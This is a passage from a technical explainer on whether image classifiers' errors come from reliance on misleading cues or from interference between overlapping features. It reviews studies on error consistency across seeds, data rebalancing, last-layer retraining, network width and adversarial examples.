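Interference errors could still be fairly common. If a network represents 10,000 features and each appears in one picture in 200, an average picture contains 50 of them, which form 1,225 pairs. If one pair in 100,000 produces a wrong label, about 1.2% of pictures contain a failing pair, which would mean about 600 errors in the test set. The network would have about 500 failing pairs, and nearly two-thirds of them would appear in the test set once or not at all, so most would not show up as repeated errors. Nobody has measured the real share of failing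 pairs, so the 1.2% is only an illustration.

Errors caused by a common cue are much easier to find again. Neuhaus and colleagues found 179 pictures for "freight car" and 77 for "hummingbird" in the same photo collection. Many of the hummingbird pictures showed red flowers because the collection contained few feeders, and the researchers had to look for feeders on another website. For both reliance and interference errors, how often an error recurs in a set of pictures therefore depends on how common its trigger is there.

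A fairer test would deliberately look for pictures with the suspected trigger, an accordion and coral together. If one picture in 40,000 has both, a collection of 9 million would contain about 225 of them. A researcher could find them by ranking the pictures by how strongly they activate both features, or could make new ones by pasting the objects together.

Even then, the error might not occur every time. In an earlier example, two features together gave the wrong class a lead of 0.2 over the right one. The other 48 features in an average picture would also shift that lead. If each had a strength of 1 and a random direction in 512 dimensions, the total shift would typically be about 0.43 either way, and the wrong class would win in about 68% of the pictures that contain the pair. With a lead of 1, it would win in about 99%. The same calculation applies to a feeder, so recurrence across pictures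 mainly shows how large the lead is, not whether training rewarded the connections behind it.

Repeated confusion between two classes is weaker evidence still. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) found that 94.2% of a vision-language model's errors on finely divided classes repeated a confusion seen in other pictures, with the same true class and the same wrong answer. It also notes that the model usually confused birds with visually related species. Two species can look alike without any misleading cue or accidental overlap, so a test should check whether the same content causes the error, not just whether the same two labels recur.

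### Measuring agreement between networks

Two accurate networks will be right about many of the same pictures by chance. To correct for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. If the networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂, then:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

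Two networks agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is 80% accurate, the agreement expected by chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they agree on 84% of pictures, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. Here, both networks are wrong on 12% of the pictures, three times the 4% expected by chance.

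Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings, the highest score was 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have quite different designs. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, ResNet-50 scored only 0.07 with people, while people scored 0.33 with each other, so the networks' shared errors were not just on pictures that everyone finds difficult. The gap between networks and people may have narrowed since then. In *LAION-C* (2025), newer models scored between 0.15 and 0.45 with people, though on different test pictures.

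Error consistency ignores which wrong label a network returns, and this is a drawback for identifying interference. If one network labels an accordion "teapot" and another labels it "drum", the measure counts that as agreement, although the errors may have nothing in common. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even identical answers do not prove that two networks use the same strategy.

Networks can also share errors because the pictures are hard to classify. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten kinds of network on a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths at each point. With one seed, all ten networks misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and all ten still misclassified 1,156 of these with every one of five seeds. Of the wrong predictions on the 1,779 pixels, 83% mistook one particular class for another, which the paper attributes to the spectra of the two classes.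 *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) likewise found far more skin images that every model misclassified than chance would produce. It used dermatologists' assessments to investigate whether the images or the networks were the cause. A similar check would help with ordinary photographs, because if people also hesitate over a picture, agreement between networks is poor evidence for either reliance or interference.

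### How many errors two seeds share

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet identically except for the random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but a typical pair gave different labels to 16% of the test images.

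These numbers put limits on how many errors recur with the same wrong label. For two equally accurate networks:

share of pictures with the same wrong label = error rate − disagreement rate + x

Here x is the share of pictures that only the first network labels correctly, and it must lie between zero and half the disagreement rate. For ResNet-50, the two networks therefore give the same wrong label on 8.1% to 16.1% of all pictures, or 34% to 67% of each network's errors. The error consistency must be at least 0.56.

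The table shows this calculation for all the networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested. BiT is a larger network pretrained on about 300 million pictures. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Network | Test pictures | Accuracy | Different labels | Errors repeated with the same label (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 34–67% |
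| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 31–66% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 54–77% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 47–74% |

ResNet-50 networks disagree much more often on ObjectNet, but they also make many more errors there, so the share of errors that recur could be the same on both datasets. The higher shares for BiT may be partly because all the BiT networks started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the final stage of training.

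Ordinary errors therefore divide into those that recur in a second network and those that don't, and both groups are substantial. The figures don't show what caused any of the errors, so this split alone doesn't justify attributing the repeated errors to feature reliance and the others to interference. Many of the repeated errors could be confusions between similar dog breeds, and many of the others could be close calls that a slight change in training would reverse.

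### Do accidental connections recur?

A more direct approach is to compare the connections inside two networks. Olah and colleagues did this with toy networks that compressed 100 features, each present in 2% of the examples, into 20 dimensions and reconstructed them. The connections that lowered the loss were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights, which did not lower it, were independent between the networks, so a weight that was strong in the first was no more likely than any other to be strong in the second.

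The researchers had stopped training early because partly trained toy networks behaved more like real ones. When they trained the networks fully, the helpful connections agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still disagreed.

The pentagon from the earlier toy example shows how overlap can be structured and still differ between seeds. If the seed alone decides which corner each of the five features goes to, accordions and coral will be the two neighbours of teapots in one network out of six. In the other five, a different pair of features will produce the false teapot. All six networks have the same geometry and number of failing combinations, but they make different errors.

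An exact repetition would be much rarer in large networks whose overlaps are independent of each other. If one pair in 100,000 fails in each network, a pair that fails in the first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in the second, so 500 failing pairs would produce an expected 0.005 repetitions. So if the teapot error recurred on the same content in a second seed, accidental and independent overlap would be a poor explanation.

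But separately trained models sometimes overlap features in the same way. Olah and colleagues had to choose the settings of a more complicated toy model carefully, because in some settings both random seeds led to the same arrangement of features. Whether accidental connections recur therefore depends on what determines the arrangement, which Stevinson and colleagues tested directly.

### When the data determines the overlap

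Stevinson and colleagues built a small classifier whose correct answers they could always calculate. Its input is a list of numbers, divided into one block per class, with most of the numbers equal to zero. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. The network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then calculates a score for each class:

h = Wₑx

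z = W_d h

Here x is the input, h is the compressed version and z is the list of class scores. The columns of Wₑ are the directions the network uses to encode evidence for each class, and the rows of W_d are the directions it uses to decode that evidence. In the trained networks, the two sets of directions roughly matched. The networks were more than 95% accurate despite the overlap.

The researchers varied which inputs tended to be active together. In the uncorrelated data, the inputs were independent of each other. In the paired data, each class was active together with a partner class. In the global data, the classes formed a ring, and each class was often active along with its neighbours.

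For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different seeds and compared all 45 pairs. They listed the overlaps between every two class directions in each network and correlated the lists within each pair. They also tested whether an attack designed for one network worked on the other. An attack here is a small change to the input that makes the network err without changing the correct answer.

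| Training data | Correlation of overlaps, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Correlation of overlaps, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that worked on the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

Stevinson and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way training limits interference. Features that are often active together interfere often, so training arranges them to keep that interference low. With uncorrelated data, many arrangements work equally well, and the random seed determines which one a model learns. Pairing fixes the angle between partners, but the pairs can still move relative to each other. The ring constrains every class, so the arrangement can vary in almost no way except by rotating as a whole.

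Rotating all the directions together doesn't change the errors, because the overlaps between directions stay the same. Stevinson and colleagues proved that if two of these networks differ only by a rotation, the same changes to the input are the most effective attacks on both.

The toy networks of Olah and colleagues also had independent features, so their disagreement between seeds fits the first row of the table. The last row contradicts the prediction that interference errors vary from seed to seed. Features still overlap because the network has too few dimensions, but the data determines where they overlap. An error caused by this overlap can then recur almost every time. However, the attacks were built to cause errors, so their transfer rates do not show how often a natural error would recur.

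### Overlap between classes in image classifiers

Photographs are highly correlated data, so their overlap patterns might recur. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers on four sets of photographs, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They used vision transformers for three of the sets and a ResNet-50 for the fourth. They inserted a bottleneck layer just before the class scores, with 20% to 100% as many dimensions as there were classes.

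They trained five networks for each setting and compared the overlaps between class directions, as in the toy experiment. The correlations between seeds ranged from 0.80 (CIFAR-10 with ten dimensions) to 0.99 (CIFAR-10 with two). Similar classes, such as "cat" and "dog", tended to have similar directions in every network.

A further experiment suggests where this agreement comes from. Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and ImageNet-21k and trained it on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck. It reached almost 100% accuracy, its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between seeds. They conclude that the earlier networks agreed because they all had difficulty separating the same classes, and that without this confusion nothing in the data favoured one order over another.

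This makes the high correlations less relevant to the teapot error, which depends on overlap between things that do not look alike. A correlation across all pairs of classes can be high because of a few similar pairs. The classes in CIFAR-100 are sorted into 20 groups of five related ones, which gives 200 related pairs out of 4,950. Suppose every related pair has an overlap of 0.6 in both networks, while the other overlaps are random and independent, with a typical size of 0.04. The overlaps in the two networks would still have a correlation of about 0.90, and their average size would be 0.055. Stevinson and colleagues measured 0.92 and 0.06 with 100 dimensions. Their results are therefore compatible with unrelated classes overlapping differently in every network, though they do not show that this happens.

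The overlap between similar classes may not count as interference in the sense used here. If a picture of a cat is often slight evidence for "dog", the overlap may lower the training loss. The researchers did not measure whether the shared overlaps had this effect. They also compared only class directions, whereas an interference error could begin with overlapping features in an earlier layer. A better test of the teapot error would compare overlaps between unrelated features, after removing pairs that look alike.

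### Equally accurate networks can rely on different cues

Reliance errors do not always recur across seeds. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can fail on new data. In a structural failure, the most accurate solution on the training distribution requires a misleading cue, so every well-trained network should use it. An example is a skin-cancer classifier that relies on ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. In an underspecified problem, several solutions are about equally accurate on ordinary test data, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one the network learns.

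D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by looking for differences between seeds that ordinary accuracy does not reveal. On heavily pixelated ImageNet pictures, the 50 ResNet-50 networks had an average accuracy of 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, more than 20 times the variation on normal pictures. A network's accuracy on normal pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues also found that language models differing only in their seed relied to different degrees on stereotyped links between gender and occupation.

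A cue that clearly makes the training task easier should therefore produce more consistent errors than one that is only as good as its alternatives. In the earlier experiment with digits and small photographs, every network used the digit because it was much easier to learn. If two backgrounds were equally easy to learn and equally predictive, different networks might rely on different ones and so make reliance errors on different pictures.

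Errors involving feeders seem closer to the kind that recurs across models. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute harmful cues mainly to the training set, though they add that not every network learns every cue. Their photographs can't be used to measure how often networks agree, because the researchers kept only those that several networks had mislabelled in the same way.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that some models with nearly identical performance relied on different parts of the input. Methods that estimate which parts of the input matter sometimes gave different explanations even for models that made the same predictions. A recurring label therefore does not prove that the same cue caused it each time.

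Variation between seeds also does not identify the cause. Models trained from different seeds could respond differently to the pixelated pictures because they differ in the cues they use, in their accidental overlaps, or in their sensitivity to blurred edges. Properties that training does not directly reward can also vary widely between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof rules out a label change under small alterations. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8%.

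Two networks are too few to estimate how often an error recurs. If an error appears in half of a group of 50 networks, the standard error of that rate is about 7 percentage points. The count should exclude the network in which the researcher first noticed the error, because the researcher chose the image for failing there. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 50 medical-image classifiers for each combination of dataset and design, which shows that experiments of this size are possible. Each group of 50 started with the same pre-trained earlier layers and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Networks that start this way could inherit the same accidental overlaps, so a test for interference should train each one from scratch.

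## Does rebalancing the training data remove the error?

The remaining test is to change the training data, rather than compare more images or seeds, then retrain the network and check whether the error is gone. An error caused by a misleading cue should disappear, and one caused by interference should persist. But "rebalancing" can mean several things, some of which should remove both kinds of error.

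### Three ways to rebalance

A developer can break the link between a cue and a label by making the cue equally common in every class. For the feeder, this means adding pictures of feeders with other animals or dropping some of the hummingbird pictures that contain one. In Alavi's linear model, the weight of a cue falls from 2.94 when it matches the label in 95% of the pictures to zero when it matches in half of them, so rebalancing should remove the reliance. The teapot error has no such link to break, because neither accordions nor coral was associated with teapots in training. Adding pictures might still help, since making coral equally common in all 1,000 classes would put some of it next to accordions, but dropping pictures would not.

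The developer can also add correctly labelled pictures of the combination that fails, such as bees on feeders labelled "bee". This should correct the errors on bees, but the network may learn a narrow exception and go on labelling empty feeders "hummingbird". Adding pictures should also reduce interference errors, because it makes a rare combination common in the training data. Take the earlier example with three features, each present in 1% of a million pictures. About 99 pictures show an accordion and coral without a teapot, and the best threshold for teapots leaves a false teapot reading of 0.093 in them. If the developer adds such pictures until there are 10,000, as many as there are pictures of teapots, the best threshold lowers the false reading to 0.047. With 100,000, it falls to 0.009.

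The easiest option is to reweight existing pictures so that mistakes on rare ones count more in the loss. In theory, this is the same as adding copies. Counting each of the 99 pictures about 100 times also gives a false reading of 0.047. But reweighting can't help if the combination never occurs in training. If it occurs only a few times, a large network can memorise those pictures without learning anything that applies to new ones.

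### Why new data can also cure interference

In that calculation, only the threshold could change. A real network can also move its feature directions, and where they move depends on which features occur together. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored correlated features in perpendicular directions if there was room. Stevinson and colleagues saw the same in their toy classifier when they paired classes in the training data: the directions for the two classes in a pair became perpendicular. Adding pictures that show accordions and coral together should therefore move those two directions from nearly opposite toward perpendicular.

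If the layer has no spare room, the error may simply move. Suppose training rearranges the three directions in the same two dimensions:

- T = (−1, 0)
- A = (0.707, 0.707)
- B = (0.707, −0.707)

The accordion and coral directions are now perpendicular. When the two objects occur together, each has a projection of 1 and the teapot has −1.41, so the network correctly detects only the accordion and coral. But when a teapot occurs with an accordion, a combination the network used to classify correctly, both objects now have a projection of 0.29, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the network misses both. With a third dimension, all three directions could be perpendicular to each other, and neither combination would fail.

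If an error disappears after someone adds pictures of the failing combination, it could therefore have been of either kind. An error that remains is also ambiguous, because a classifier can still rely on a cue after an attempt to rebalance the data.

### Why reweighting can fail on a misleading cue

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found such a failure in networks large enough to fit every training picture. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, about 1% of which show blond men. Researchers in this field group pictures by class and cue (for example, blond men and blond women) and report the accuracy or error on the group the classifier handles worst.

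Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups so that each counted equally in the loss. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. As width increased, the average error fell but the worst-group error rose above 60%, even though the widest networks labelled every training picture of the rare group correctly.

Their explanation is that a large network tends to memorise as few pictures as possible. Suppose the cue misleads in 10% of 3,000 training pictures, and the core feature, which is noisier, misleads in 20%. A network has to memorise 300 exceptions if it uses the cue and 600 if it uses the core feature. Weighting the 300 pictures more heavily changes neither number, so the network still relies on the cue. They showed that, in a linear version of the problem, the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same classifier once a model can fit all the training data.

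In the example, discarding pictures until the groups are the same size leaves 600 pictures, with 300 exceptions to the cue and about 120 to the core feature, so the core feature now requires less memorising than the cue. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, keeping only 3.4% of the training pictures. A large network then had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and its average error was about as low as that of the best small network trained on the full set.

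An error that remains after reweighting may still be a reliance error. A fair test has to change the mix of training pictures, or at least check that the network has not just memorised the rare ones.

### What happens when the link is broken

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of its 4,795 training pictures the background matches the type of bird, and only 56 pictures show a water bird on land. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made versions of the dataset that varied how often the background matched the bird, and trained a ResNet-50 on each. They tested the networks on birds with ordinary backgrounds and on the same kinds of birds against plain grey.

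| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The results in the middle column are what we would expect from the definition of a reliance error. The more reliable the background was in training, the more errors the network made when the background was misleading. Most of those errors disappeared when the training data had no link between background and label.

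More surprisingly, the last column shows that even a network trained without any pictures of water birds on land could recognise the birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. It had learned the core features, but the background outweighed them in its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a picture were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the effects of the cue and the core feature are roughly additive here.

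These networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which has many classes of birds, so some of the core features may have come from there. To rule this out, the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those Shah and colleagues used, with a handwritten digit as the easy cue and a harder image as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, the core feature could still be read from the network's activations almost as accurately as if there had been no digit. When the digit matched in every picture, this remained true for some of the harder images but not for small photographs of cars and trucks. A network may not learn the core feature well if a much easier cue always matches the label in training.

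### Retraining only the last layer

If the network has already learned the core features, changing how it weighs them should be enough to remove the error. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the usual way, then froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer from scratch on a small set of pictures with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. This matched the best methods that retrain the whole network, some of which need a group label for every training picture.

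Retraining the last layer introduces a new layer and trains it on a different mix of images. To separate these two effects, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data, and it did harm when the retraining data was worse balanced. A retrained layer performed about as well as a whole network trained on data with the same ratio.

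This also explains why some methods seemed to work without balanced groups. One gives more weight to pictures that the original network labels with low confidence. The cue misleads in most of these pictures, so the method balances the groups without anyone labelling them. Hill and colleagues found that weighting can be safer when retraining only the last layer than in full training. On CelebA, weighting the classes equally from the start gave very poor worst-group accuracy, but repeating the weighting on the last layer alone brought it back to the level of the best fully trained network.

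In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to misleading cues. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves had limited success using it to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture. On pictures where the two conflict, the original network classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures without their usual textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81%.

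Last-layer retraining helps tell the two kinds of error apart because it keeps the earlier layers frozen. In the original three-feature example, an accordion and coral together produce the same activation vector as a faint teapot. If that overlap is in the frozen layers, no new last layer can separate the two pictures, whatever data it is trained on. An error that last-layer retraining removes must therefore come from the final connections between features and classes. This fits a reliance error but doesn't rule out interference, because class directions can overlap too.

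### Rebalancing ImageNet without new pictures

Waterbirds has two classes and one known cue. Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to ImageNet, where they ranked pictures by how strongly each one shows the spurious cues of its class. They adjusted only the last layer of five existing networks, using the 100 training pictures with the weakest cues from each of the 357 affected classes. The gap in accuracy between pictures with strong and weak cues shrank by 10 to 20 percentage points, to below 5, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

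Their controls make the result more convincing. Adjusting the last layer on 100 random pictures per class did not close the gap, so extra training alone does not explain the result. Adjusting it on pictures the network had mislabelled did not close the gap either, and reduced overall accuracy more. This suggests that adding mislabelled pictures back into the training data is a poor substitute for breaking the link. Wang and colleagues also argue that collecting more pictures in the same way would not help, because the cue would be just as common in them.

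Their fix addresses objects that appear without their usual cue, such as an otter on land. It adds no pictures of the cue without the object, so it does not directly test whether the classifier still labels an empty feeder "hummingbird".

A drop in overall accuracy after rebalancing may help tell the two errors apart. Removing a connection that helped on the training distribution should lower accuracy there, while removing a purely accidental one should not. Kirichenko and colleagues found that average accuracy on Waterbirds, with groups weighted as in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% after last-layer retraining. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar tradeoff for a simpler model, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on data like the training data. In practice, a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because retraining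 the last layer on a small set may itself cause one, and some reliance connections contribute very little to average accuracy.

### Fixes that leave the data alone

Neuhaus and colleagues removed the effect of known cues without any retraining. Their method, SpuFix, uses the components they had found for each class. The class score is the sum of the components' contributions and a constant, so SpuFix can subtract the contribution of a harmful cue whenever it is positive:

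corrected score = score − Σ max(contribution, 0), summed over the harmful cues of the class

If the feeder component adds 1.2 to the score for "hummingbird", the correction subtracts 1.2, but it does nothing if the component lowers the score. To apply the correction to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with the original component across the class's training pictures.

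On Neuhaus and colleagues' test of pictures that show only the cue, the robust ResNet-50's score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, where 1 is perfect, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. They say that several of the extra errors occurred because the object was not visible, so the cue had been the only basis for a correct answer. Standard networks gained much less. ConvNeXt-L, for example, improved from 0.803 to 0.819, with no loss of accuracy.

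SpuFix shows that these connections cause errors, but it would work just as well on an accidental connection, since subtracting a contribution removes its effect whatever its origin. Its targets are likely to be reliance because the researchers found them using components that describe how the training pictures of a class differ from one another. A feature that never appeared with the class would be unlikely to be among those components.

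Whitening the activations, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, can also reduce reliance on spurious features. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whitened the activations before training a new last layer. They left the groups unbalanced and used no group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also rose on CelebA.

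Whitening can help because training usually penalises large weights. If the activations vary five times as much along the background's direction as along the bird's, the background can have the same effect on the score with a weight one-fifth as large, and the penalty, which depends on the square of the weight, is 25 times smaller. Whitening removes this advantage, so it helps only if the misleading cue is a feature with large variation. Holstege and colleagues found no significant improvement on a language task where the cue was the presence of words like "never".

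Whitening reduces reliance even though it changes only the geometry, and new pictures can reduce interference. This makes it harder to tell the two kinds of error apart by whether a change in geometry or a change in data helps.

### Leaving out the failing combination

A more selective experiment might still separate the two kinds of error. Suppose a developer adds correctly labelled pictures of empty feeders and of feeders with squirrels or sparrows, but none with bees. If the network then labels a bee on a feeder "bee", it has generally stopped treating feeders as evidence for hummingbirds. For the teapot error, the developer would add pictures of coral and of accordions, each with many other objects, but never the two together. Since the harmful combination is still missing from the data, the training would not directly correct the error.

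The prediction for the teapot is uncertain because adding pictures of coral makes the coral feature less sparse, which strengthens the pressure during training to reduce its overlap with all other features, including the teapot's. The developer would need to compare the result with a second network trained on the same number of extra accordions and coral reefs, but with the two shown together. If the error disappeared only in the second network, that would be fairly good evidence of interference. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

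### Does a wider network help?

Rebalancing the data can remove both errors, so it is a poor way to tell them apart. Widening the layer may be a better test because it should affect them differently. Interference comes from a shortage of dimensions, and a wider layer has more of them, but a feeder would still be just as predictive of hummingbirds.

Stevinson and colleagues removed the bottleneck in their toy classifier by giving it as many dimensions as classes. The network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The researchers then kept the number of dimensions fixed and increased the number of classes. The table shows how many inputs the network still classified correctly under attack.

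| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy is below 100% even with one class per dimension, probably because some mistakes are unrelated to overlap. In another experiment, one class was forced to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks on the other classes then did not change the inputs for that class. These results are strong evidence that overlap caused the errors in this network.

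Stevinson and colleagues got a different result with image classifiers. When they widened the bottleneck of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, and accuracy on normal pictures rose from 58% to 89%. Accuracy under attack barely moved, from 11.5% to 13.8%. As a share of the pictures each network classified correctly without an attack, accuracy under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. The researchers point out that accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures improved with width while accuracy under attack did not, so the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But removing most of the overlap between classes also did not make the network harder to attack, so crowding in the last layer was not the main weakness that remained.

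For reliance errors, the effect of width depends on how the network was trained. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks did worse on the rare group when trained with reweighting, but better when pictures were discarded to equalise the groups. With ordinary training, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. These experiments date from 2020 and used small networks by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for newer ones.

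Reliance and interference errors therefore don't respond in opposite ways in general. With ordinary training, widening a layer would more plausibly reduce interference errors and leave reliance errors roughly unchanged. If so, an error that disappears in a wider network trained on the same pictures is better evidence of interference than one that disappears after the developer adds data.

### What could confuse a test of width

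A wider layer may not lead the network to use more dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers whose last layer had 384 dimensions and no bottleneck, and varied the weight decay, which is the penalty on large weights. At the lowest setting, 29 directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the layer's activations, and at the highest, only six did. With stronger weight decay, the overlaps between class directions also predicted much better how an attack would change the scores of other classes (the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79). Strong weight decay had much the same effect as a narrow bottleneck, so a test that varies width has to measure how many dimensions the network uses.

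Weight decay does not provide a separate test for telling the two kinds of error apart. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights improved accuracy on the worst group in their large networks, but this again depended on reweighting. In the networks of Stevinson and colleagues, a stronger penalty made crowding worse, but that result concerns deliberate attacks, not natural mistakes.

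Stevinson and colleagues note that larger models tend to represent more features, so enlarging the network may not ease the crowding. Widening every layer, as Sagawa and colleagues did on CelebA, also makes a network more accurate, better at memorising and possibly quicker to learn the core feature. Any of these effects could remove either an interference error or a feature-reliance error.

The network that Wilkinson and Anley trained on handwritten digits avoids most of these problems, because its two branches differ only in the bottleneck. A researcher should be able to do something similar with an ordinary classifier by freezing the layers before a suspected bottleneck, training a narrow and a wide version of the layers after it on the same pictures, and repeating this with several seeds. If the teapot error appeared regularly in the narrow version and never in the wide one, crowding in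 the bottleneck would be the likely cause. If it appeared in both, the cause could be a misleading cue, feature contamination or an overlap in one of the frozen layers.

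## Are adversarial examples interference or reliance on fragile cues?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, without changing its true class, to make a classifier get it wrong. In photographs, the change is usually too small to see. Reliance and interference compete most directly as explanations for these errors. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the errors occur because classifiers rely on real but fragile patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that overlap between features causes them instead.

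An attack adjusts an image's pixels while the network's weights stay fixed, either to raise the loss or to lower it for a chosen wrong class. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original. With a limit of 8/255, for example, no colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale may change by more than 8.

### Fragile features that predict the label

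Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the most damaging allowed change δ to each picture:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose ear shape and a faint texture both average 0.5 on the first measure. If an attack can lower the ear feature by 0.1 and the texture feature by 2, the ear feature still averages 0.4 under attack. The texture feature averages −1.5 and points to the wrong class, so it is not robust, even though it is useful.

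Ordinary training does not favor the ears, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label in unaltered pictures. An error caused by flipping the texture is therefore a reliance error under the loss criterion. The texture isn't necessarily a spurious cue, since it could be the animal's own fur.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the data matters by rebuilding the training pictures so that they mainly contained the features used by a robust network. That network came from adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures with the correct labels. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures then produced a fairly robust classifier. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. With attacks limited to 3/255, training on the rebuilt pictures gave 42.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.7%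 for the original pictures. At 8/255, it gave only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training itself.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the changes made by an attack contain anything that helps classify normal pictures. They altered every training picture so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with incorrect labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

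In one version, they chose the wrong class at random. In the other, it depended on the true class, so that, for example, every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer was labeled "dog". The visible features in the second version are consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned only those features would classify a real cat as "deer".

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
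|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked towards a class fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The new networks must have learned something from the attacks that also predicts the labels of real pictures. They would not have learned this from attacks that only exploited a quirk of the first network.

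In the random version, an attack towards "cat" may also make the visible features very slightly more catlike. Because the labels are otherwise random, a network can learn from even such a faint link between those features and the label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that these traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed version avoids this problem because its visible features count against the assigned label. Its 43.7% accuracy is therefore stronger evidence, although it is lower.

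### Attacks that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other attacks carry no such information. Nakkiran attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using ten more ResNet-18s trained from different seeds. Each step moved the picture towards the wrong class for the first network while keeping it in the correct class for the other ten. He then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels.

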